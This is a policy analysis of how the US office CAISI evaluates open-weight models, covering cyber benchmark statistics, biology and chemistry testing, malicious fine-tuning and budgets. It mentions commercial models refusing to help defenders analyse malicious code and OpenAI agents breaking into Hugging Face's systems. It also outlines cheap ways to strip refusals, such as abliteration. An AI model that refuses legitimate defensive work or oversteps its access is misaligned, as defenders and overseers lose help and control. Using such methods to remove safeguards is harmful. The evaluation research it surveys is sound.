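The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores from the Kimi K3 assessment of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The test covered 41 flaws with 16 flags each, or 656 flags in total. If the two institutes counted flags as CAISI had for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 captured about 211, GLM-5.2 about 160 and the American models about 500. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models averaged 20, so its score does not mean that it broke into a third of its targets.

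The standard error of a percentage is usually calculated as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of independent tries. The range within two standard errors of the score is roughly a 95% interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true rate. The institutes drew Kimi K3's interval on a chart without printing the numbers, but CAISI's earlier report allows an estimate. That report gives an error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2, which matches the formula's result for about 2,000 tries and would be consistent with three passes through the 656 flags. Assuming the same number of tries for both models, Kimi K3's interval is about 30% to 34% and GLM-5.2's is about 22% to 26%. The intervals don't overlap, so Kimi K3 looks clearly better.

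That calculation treats every flag as an independent try, but the 16 flags for one flaw tend to succeed or fail together, because a model that can't crash the program won't go on to control it. At the opposite extreme, if each flaw counted as a single try, n would be 41. Kimi K3's interval would widen to about 18% to 46% and GLM-5.2's to about 11% to 38%, which would make their ranking doubtful. The correct intervals lie between these extremes. The comparison is firmer than the wide intervals suggest because both models faced the same 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 also did better on the network test. Even with one try per flaw, the leading American models' interval would be about 63% to 89%, so their lead over Kimi K3 is clear.

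Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts at full takeover, but its true success rate could still be a few per cent, which would matter to an attacker with many targets. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would fail all 41 attempts about once in twenty.

Error intervals don't account for the choices testers make when setting up a test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later. That difference is larger than the published error would suggest, so the two set-ups probably differed. If a small change in set-up can move a score by three percentage points, a determined attacker's improvements could move it further.

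### Objections to CAISI's methods

DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about how far V4 Pro lagged behind leading models. In its technical report, DeepSeek rated the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. An evaluator could produce almost any lag by choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and that they include two whose questions developers could not have trained on. One of those two is CAISI's own and is unpublished, which protects the test but prevents outsiders from checking it.

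UK AISI's results offer a partial check on CAISI's cyber findings. UK AISI found V4 Pro comparable to a closed model released five months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro was weaker than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not the strongest of its time. For GLM-5.2, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, and CAISI's cyber comparison falls at the short end of that range. The two offices got similar results with different tests, though they share methods and have worked together for years.

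The presentation of CAISI's results is more suspect than the measurements themselves. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A benchmark can't establish the second claim. CAISI has since reported results favorable to Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist agent hijacking better than other open-weight models. CAISI would probably have left these findings out if it wanted only to discredit competitors.

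A more serious weakness is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. CAISI used a plain harness, recommended settings and modest budgets. This keeps comparisons fair, but it measures what a model does with ordinary effort, and the people CAISI worries about may try much harder. UK AISI says its own set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it did no special optimisation. CAISI's published tests also leave out retraining.

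Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what permissions an agent receives. Testing an open-weight model before release can't fully account for this, because testers can try only a few of the systems people will build around the model. It would be sensible to test with a strong harness that an attacker could easily find, because a weak one can make the model seem safer than it is.

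CAISI and SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported different refusal results for GLM-5.2, mostly because they framed their requests differently. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it found no refusals on exploit-building tasks that didn't state one. SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

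Refusals can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

CAISI has acknowledged some of these problems in its guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research on reliability, which for an agent means succeeding consistently. CAISI's NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators get more valid statistics when they state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. CAISI could apply that advice to its ExploitBench scores,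 since readers have to guess from the error ranges how it treated the flags.

The results also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, a few weeks after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights because of the cyber risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The same article cited Kimi K3's failure to execute arbitrary code as a sign that the alarm might be exaggerated, but that result is poor evidence about GLM-5.3, a different model from a different company. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of GLM-5.3.

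### Biology

CAISI's published tests of biological ability date from late 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The biological tests measured how well the models could help with laboratory research, such as working with DNA and protein sequences, and the testers gave the models specialist software for some tasks. Both models were closed and are now far behind the frontier.

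The Institute also wanted to test more specialised systems, and in October 2024 it asked for public advice on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, including those that scientists train on biological data rather than ordinary text. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) urged it to develop a standard suite of tests for dangerous capabilities. The think tank CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* later recommended that CAISI, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, evaluate biological design tools, which can propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Academic groups build many of these tools and often publish the weights, so open release and biological risk may overlap most in these tools. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of any of them.

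Since then there have been only small signs of biological work. SecureBio reported that in 2025 it briefed CAISI staff who were working on biology-related standards. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered natural sciences, but it used general exam questions and olympiad problems, which don't test weapons knowledge.

Among CAISI's published evaluations of open-weight models, only the GLM-5.2 report includes a benchmark on sensitive biology. CAISI asked the model a selection of sensitive questions and measured how often it answered fully and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI says the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that invents a detailed but useless protocol would score as badly as one that gives a working protocol.

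Outside testers have published more on closed models. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filter switched off. The model did better than every human expert on SecureBio's question sets, and its results on the hands-on tasks were strong but less conclusive. The hands-on results matter more, though they are harder to interpret, because a test on which the model beats every expert can't show how much further its ability goes.

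Developers have been trying to make their tests more like real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In the first, the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, which it could not have seen in training. In the second, it had to invent new computational methods, which were graded for accuracy and novelty. In the third, it worked through a simulated laboratory workflow, modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms. UK AISI publishes trends in chemistry and biology alongside its cyber results. CAISI's published biology tests lag behind the work of both OpenAI and UK AISI.

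Private testing may differ, since the access agreements allow classified work and the TRAINS Taskforce brings in experts from Energy Department laboratories. Results from classified questions would stay classified, so nobody outside government can assess how good the tests are.

### Chemistry

The one clear public record of chemical testing is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published on 28 October 2026 and built with CAISI under a research agreement from February 2025. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin. DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Most are ordinary questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

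Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models often differed from the experts on how dangerous a question was. Even when a model identified that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more readily in the opposite case, but the models showed no such pattern.

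DualChem goes a step beyond CAISI's biology benchmark by measuring accuracy, but it is still a set of questions. Sehwag described the aim as finding out how much uplift a novice could get, and a score of 67% doesn't measure that without a test on novices. No one has said what score should worry officials. Scale ran the tests itself, and CAISI does not appear to have published a chemical result for any named model.

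### What would carry over to an American open model

CAISI could already run all its published cyber tests on an American open-weight model, and it came close to doing so in its 2025 evaluations, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss as a comparison. To test a model before release, it would need the weights or at least access to a hosted version. The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much narrower testing can be with hosted access alone.

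CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment a week after Moonshot launched the model. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after that model's release, but it cites a stock-market value from 17 July, so CAISI evidently finished it later than the stated date. Giving CAISI the weights a month before publication would probably leave enough time for the standard cyber tests, but perhaps not for much retraining or for fixing whatever the tests found.

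The public record does not show that CAISI has measured the dangerous biological or chemical capabilities of any open-weight model, American or Chinese. No technical obstacle prevents such tests, since question sets work on any model and testers could copy open weights onto an isolated computer in a classified laboratory without the developer's help, which is harder with a closed model. A developer judging the value of submitting its model would have to take CAISI's competence in these fields largely on trust.

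Developers' own tests fill part of the gap. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes chemical and biological tests of an open-weight coding model. The tests cover scientific knowledge and the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, but the report acknowledges that they don't cover every ability that could help in real-world use. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes retraining the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

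To judge a new American model's uplift in biology, CAISI would also need to know how well existing open models perform there. It has published how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions but not how often the answers are right, so its public results don't yet provide a baseline.

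## Testing what others could turn the released weights into

CAISI's published evaluations test an open-weight model roughly as its developer released it. That understates the risk, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know how harmful a capable group could make the model.

### How people change a released model

The simplest change is to remove the model's trained refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects early estimates of what this takes. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power, and another removed a model's safeguards with about 100 training examples. Removal has since become easier. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open weights, describes a method that needs a single prompt and another, "abliteration",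 that needs no further training because it suppresses the internal signal behind refusals.

Attackers may not have to do this themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, treats abliteration as a counter-terrorism problem.

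Removing refusals exposes abilities the model already has, while other changes can add to them. Users can train the model on specialist material, connect it to a search engine or give it a better harness. They can also merge the weights of two models, or give the harmless-looking parts of a task to a stronger closed model and the rest to the altered open model.

Most people who download a model will do none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. These attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a company that publishes weights could make its own commercial products easier to attack.

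*The Open Weight Paradox* objects that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, compromised its safety training. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data, monitor what customers do with the result and shut the service down. The experiment is a good reason to test those services too, though it doesn't make open releases safer.

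### Malicious fine-tuning as a test

Testers can imitate a determined attacker by altering the model and measuring the result. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and called it malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are little help in judging a copy that no longer refuses.

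Testers first choose a hypothetical attacker and a budget. The budget needs to be large enough to show what a serious group could do, but too small to build an equally capable model, because an organisation that could do that would gain little from someone else's weights. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not have built it.

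The testers then remove the refusals and train the model in one dangerous field. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Most of the tasks are harmless stand-ins, such as competition hacking challenges and questions about ordinary laboratory work. The testers have to keep the altered weights private, as OpenAI did, because they may be more dangerous than the originals.

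Finally, testers compare the altered model with existing ones. Comparing it with the best closed models shows how capable it is in absolute terms, which is most useful if someone has already judged how dangerous those models are. The gap between them also matters to defenders. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

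Comparing the altered model with open models that people can already download shows how much the release would add. An altered model could be far less capable than the best closed models and still be the best free tool for an attacker.

Relying only on this comparison can let risk build up over time. If each open model is slightly better than the last, every release can look acceptable, but after ten releases attackers have a much better tool. OpenAI gave this reason for advising developers to consider absolute risk as well.

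### What OpenAI found with gpt-oss

OpenAI first rewarded a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to browse the web while answering questions, and gave it extra practice in the skill where it was furthest behind experts. One test required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered one beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The altered model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after the extra practice. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 54% on one such test.

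The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. At the time, o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In four further tests with SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average.

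Its lead over other open models was small. Across OpenAI's four tests, it was comparable to Kimi K2 on one, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on another, within the margin of error of all three open competitors on a third, and significantly ahead on the last. On SecureBio's tests, it was about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

The cyber training achieved much less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training. Scores rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On simulated networks, all the models failed every time unless they received hints. Other ways of improving performance, such as letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

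An attacker could also retry failed attacks. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching copies of public software on its own machines, but they would be conspicuous against a live target.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either biology and chemistry or cyber. OpenAI accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and the results contributed to its decision to publish.

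This was a serious test, but OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had set. It also acknowledged that it might not have reached the model's limits. Its training sets were small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were basic. The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain those models and compared the worst case for gpt-oss with ordinary versions of them.

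The cyber result is the least likely to hold for newer models. OpenAI attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which hacking practice did little to fix. Open models have since become much better at long tasks, and Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Specialist training might add more to a model that already has general agent skills.

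### Removing the knowledge before training

A developer can also try to leave less for an attacker to recover by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. They then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed.

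The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. In the milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

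The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. They then fine-tuned the models on threat-related text for up to 10,000 steps (single adjustments of the weights) and up to 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after the main training.

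Even so, an attack of that size is cheap. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One modern chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 12 hours and cost roughly $25 to rent at $2 an hour. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that attacks of thousands of steps would cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether finding suitable training text would be a real obstacle.

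The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with documents supplied in the prompt.

These models were small, and the authors did not intend them to be competitive. They trained the models only until the baseline reached 50% on the public WMDP-Bio test, where guessing would score 25%. It is not yet known whether the defence would work as well in a model hundreds of times more expensive.

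OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related data in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. To see whether this mattered, it removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. This is probably compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' result, because halving the material leaves a large model plenty to learn from, while they deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep a model from gaining technical knowledge, but that its success depends on how developers do it. They are less sure about hacking, where the dangerous knowledge is closely tied to the knowledge that defenders need.

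### What the 2026 research changes

Research published in 2026 gives testers little reason to rely on safeguards built into the weights. Papers proposing new defences often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps of such training. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

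One reason for the difference is that each team chooses its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests covering nine kinds of tampering and applied it to 21 open-weight models and protected variants. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) studied five defences designed to stop attackers from retraining a model. The designers of these defences had assumed that an attacker would need to fine-tune the model, so they had not tested against abliteration, which the defences did not reliably stop. Adding a second type of protection to one of the defences made it more robust to both fine-tuning and abliteration.

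A pre-release test should therefore assume that the model's refusals are gone. If a developer says that its model resists tampering, outsiders should attack it in several different ways before trusting the claim at all. Testers should also record whether the model could reason at length before answering. *Fool's Gold* notes that this can change the outcome, but few such tests report it. Filtering deserves more credit than the other defences, but testers should give the filtered model documents and a search tool before concluding that it is ignorant.

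Few developers seem to test this way. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Whether CAISI does this

CAISI's own draft guidance recommends testing what others could turn a model into. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) is the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, written before the institute was renamed CAISI. It advises developers to get the best performance they can on tests of dangerous abilities, including by fine-tuning the model. It also advises them to allow for the difference when they interpret the results if a real attacker could spend more effort than the testers did.

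The draft also covers models that people could "easily" modify to become dangerous, so a developer can't rely on how the model behaves at release. It tells testers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the weights. It suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to improve a model after release. It also suggests that developers planning to publish weights sell access first to learn how people use the model, and points out that there are few ways to undo a release once the weights are widely available.

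The draft does not oppose open release, and its advice is voluntary. It applies only to models with at least tens of billions of weights, which leaves out many small open models. It also relies partly on the Biden executive order that Trump rescinded in 2025. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version.

CAISI has not followed this advice in its published work on open models. None of its five evaluations of Chinese models describes any fine-tuning, although it had the weights for four of the models. UK AISI and CAISI updated the fifth evaluation, of Kimi K3, on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights were due to be released. They still called the results preliminary and described no retraining.

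Retraining only the Chinese models would have spoiled the comparison with American ones, but without retraining, the results don't show how dangerous a specialised copy would be. CAISI may do more in private, since its access agreements allow it to test versions with weaker safeguards, but nobody has reported that it fine-tunes them.

### Weakened safeguards and further training

A reduced-safeguard version is much easier to test than a fine-tuned one, and for some models it may be enough. It shows what the model can already do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI attributed most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals would have made no difference, and further training added little.

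But the gap between the two versions could be much wider for a model whose developer had filtered its training data. That model would still look harmless with its refusals removed, because it would lack the knowledge to be dangerous. An attacker with the right text could train some of that knowledge back in or supply it in the prompt. The same could happen with a strong general model that nobody had yet trained in a particular field.

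CAISI could use the cheaper version as a screen, since the draft guidance recommends starting with inexpensive tests and moving to costlier ones if the results are worrying or unclear. If a model trained on unfiltered data scored far below available open models when tested with no refusals and good tools, CAISI could reasonably skip the expensive training. A model that scored close to them, or one whose training data the developer had filtered, would need the full test.

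### Fitting the test into 30 days

The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered closed model. No rule gives CAISI the same period with an open model, but 30 days is a useful point of comparison.

The cost of computing is the easiest part to estimate. OpenAI did not publish how long its training took or what it spent, but it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about 21 days or 2,000 chips for a little over 10. At $5 million, 2,000 chips would run for 52 days, so even a large cluster could match only the low end of that budget range within the window.

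The schedule below assumes that CAISI receives the weights on the first day, trains the model in only one field and succeeds on the first attempt.

| Step | Basis for the estimate | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests on the model as released | The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after launch | 1–7 |
| Removing refusals and checking the result | Under $200 of computing for a 70-billion-weight model | 1–3 |
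| Training in one dangerous field | $1 million of computing on 2,000 chips | 4–14 |
| Repeating the tests on the altered model | About a week again | 15–21 |
| Discussing the results with the developer | Whatever time remains | 22–30 |

With 1,000 chips, training would end on day 24 and the repeated tests on day 31. Testing biology and cyber together would require twice as many chips or a second training run. A failed run could use up all the spare time.

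The schedule also leaves out time to collect training material, which OpenAI found needed careful work by experts in each field. CAISI would have to do this before a model arrived. It could also retrain the leading open models in advance, because their weights are already public. It would then have the fair comparison OpenAI lacked, and would need to retrain only the new model during the 30 days.

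Nine days is enough time to decide to delay a release, but probably not enough to repair the model. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half, but it works only if the developer then retrains the model from scratch. A company that received a bad result on day 21 could realistically postpone publication, offer the model only through its own servers for a while, or publish a weaker model.

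Studies with human volunteers fit much less well. A small study of computer-based tasks might be possible if CAISI had already recruited the volunteers and written the tasks. Its draft guidance advises researchers who squeeze weeks of work into hours to shrink the task or allow proportionally more time. The study would also need enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and time for them to learn to use the model.

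A laboratory study would not fit into pre-release testing. The guidance describes these studies as the most comprehensive kind and the most resource-intensive. They need specialised facilities and enough time for participants to attempt each task several times, because participants usually improve a good deal after their first failures. The guidance gives the example of an organisation that runs them once a year.

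The draft suggests a substitute that could work within the month. If researchers have already run a laboratory study with one model, testers can compare a new model with it on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. If the new model does much worse, they could conclude that the risk is manageable without a new laboratory study. If it does better, the comparison could not show that it is safe to publish, and a proper answer would take a new study and a longer delay.

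## Staff, money, computing power and classified facilities

CAISI can test an unreleased model during a month of early access only if it has staff and computers available. Congress gives it about $10 million a year, none of its teams was hiring in autumn 2026, and it borrows much of its weapons expertise from other agencies. It could probably run its standard tests on several American open-weight models a year. Retraining those models, as a capable attacker would, could use up most of its budget.

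### What Congress pays for

For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the official explanation quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026).

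CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget at about $15 million, with the loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so CAISI may now have less money than a year ago.

The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the total as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, slides from 16 June. The difference is probably an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for NIST's whole AI programme.

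The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology research by 35%, from $58.4 million to $38 million, leaving CAISI with less biological work to draw on within NIST. CAISI does not appear to have received the requested increase, as ABC News still reported its allocation as $10 million a year on 8 November, five weeks into fiscal 2027. A House bill to establish the office in law would provide $20 million.

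The same story put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That looks too high, because American federal spending is roughly four times British public spending. A proportional figure would be nearer $320 million, which is still far more than CAISI's allocation.

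### How many people work there

NIST does not appear to publish CAISI's headcount. Its whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, had 93 positions in fiscal 2026. The 2027 request would add 34 positions for $16 million, or about $470,000 each with equipment and contracts. At that rate, CAISI's $11 million base would pay for about 23 people. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so the base would pay for at most about 31 people if CAISI bought nothing else. A core staff of roughly 20 to 30 therefore seems likely, plus guest researchers and people on loan.

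Pay makes recruiting difficult. NIST's request assumed salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for its new scientists and engineers. Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI needed to attract talented people for "tours of duty". The office's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after President Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the government dismissed another director, Collin Burns, within days of appointing him. Burns had come from Anthropic's technical staff, and unnamed officials said nobody had told them about his appointment. Goldman reported both moves. At least four people have led the office since the start of 2025, including the current acting head.

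More money would not solve every staffing problem. In fiscal 2025 NIST's AI programme committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million Congress gave it. These figures cover more than CAISI, but they suggest that hiring or internal approval was also slow. Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported in December 2025 that CAISI was expanding and looking for experts. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology, and none was hiring.

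Some staff have since left, according to ABC News. Reuters reported that three senior officials were to move to the White House. If the headcount estimate is right, they are about a tenth of the staff. They might go on directing tests from there, but losing even one experienced tester would noticeably affect an office this small.

### Computing power

CAISI has not disclosed how much computing power it owns or rents. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. The 2027 request has no separate line for computing, but it includes $1.8 million more for equipment and $1.9 million more for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges. Part of either increase could pay for computing. IFP's model sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs. With a $15 million budget, that is about $1 million a year.

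A million dollars is plenty for running models. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 chips, and a tester would probably rent four servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the 32 chips would cost $64 an hour, or about $11,000 for a week.

For a small test, using the developer's own service would usually be cheaper than renting chips, because the service charges for the text processed, while rented chips cost money even when idle. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at its network attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. At that price, CAISI would have to make more than 230 attempts in a week before renting servers became cheaper, assuming the servers could handle that many.

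CAISI has other reasons to run an open model itself. It can keep its questions from the developer, choose the settings, and retrain the weights. One attempt at retraining a model in one dangerous field costs $1 million at the low end of the budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker. That is about 90 times the cost of running the model normally for a week, and roughly all that CAISI can probably afford to spend on computing in a year.

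### What CAISI borrows from other agencies

The NSA, one of CAISI's partners in the TRAINS Taskforce, can help with cyber tests by contributing its knowledge, much of it classified, of how capable attackers work. CAISI has also tried to hire people with some of this knowledge. NIST advertised a job comparing models' hacking skills with adversaries' real tactics, using a special hiring authority for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates".

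For chemical and biological tests, the Energy Department's laboratories have secure sites and scientists with security clearances, who can discuss a model's answers there. The National Institutes of Health adds medical and biological expertise. IFP expects CAISI to develop these tests jointly with the Energy or Homeland Security departments, which would reduce the number of specialists CAISI needs. The 34 new positions in the 2027 request include two senior specialists in offensive hacking and two physical scientists, but none has a biological job title. Some of the evaluation scientists could be biologists, since federal titles are broad, but CAISI would probably still rely on other agencies for most of its biological expertise.

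CAISI's access agreements allow classified testing, but NIST doesn't mention classified computers in its case for the 2027 increase. CAISI presumably depends on machines that belong to other agencies. This arrangement suits open-weight models well because staff can copy the files to those machines. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the government's largest computers, which could provide the computing power for retraining, though nobody has reported that CAISI uses them this way.

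CAISI's partners also have their own work to do, and no public document commits any of them to release people within a set time. Borrowed experts could therefore arrive too late to help with a 30-day test.

### Outside contractors and partners

In October 2025, Signature Science, a Texas contractor, announced an agreement under which CAISI could order up to $3 million of work on chemical and biological benchmarks (Signature Science, 2025). The company employs specialists who act as attackers, and it runs laboratory studies of whether novices can do expert work with a model's help. It said the agreement's purposes include testing both general and specialised scientific models before release. Neither side has disclosed how much work CAISI has ordered. Even as a maximum, $3 million is a large sum for an office with $10 million a year, and it suggests that CAISI takes these risks more seriously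 than its few publications on them would indicate.

The partnership with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, addresses the concern that a developer may not want to hand over its weights and a government may not want to show the developer its test questions. According to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes the arrangement as joint research, so it doesn't show that CAISI already tests models this way.

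OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial of testing a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of an H100 chip that hides its contents from the computer's operator. Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own, and an AI safety institute hosted a set of biology questions. Once an open-weight model is published, its weights no longer need to be secret, but the questions should stay secret for much longer because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them.

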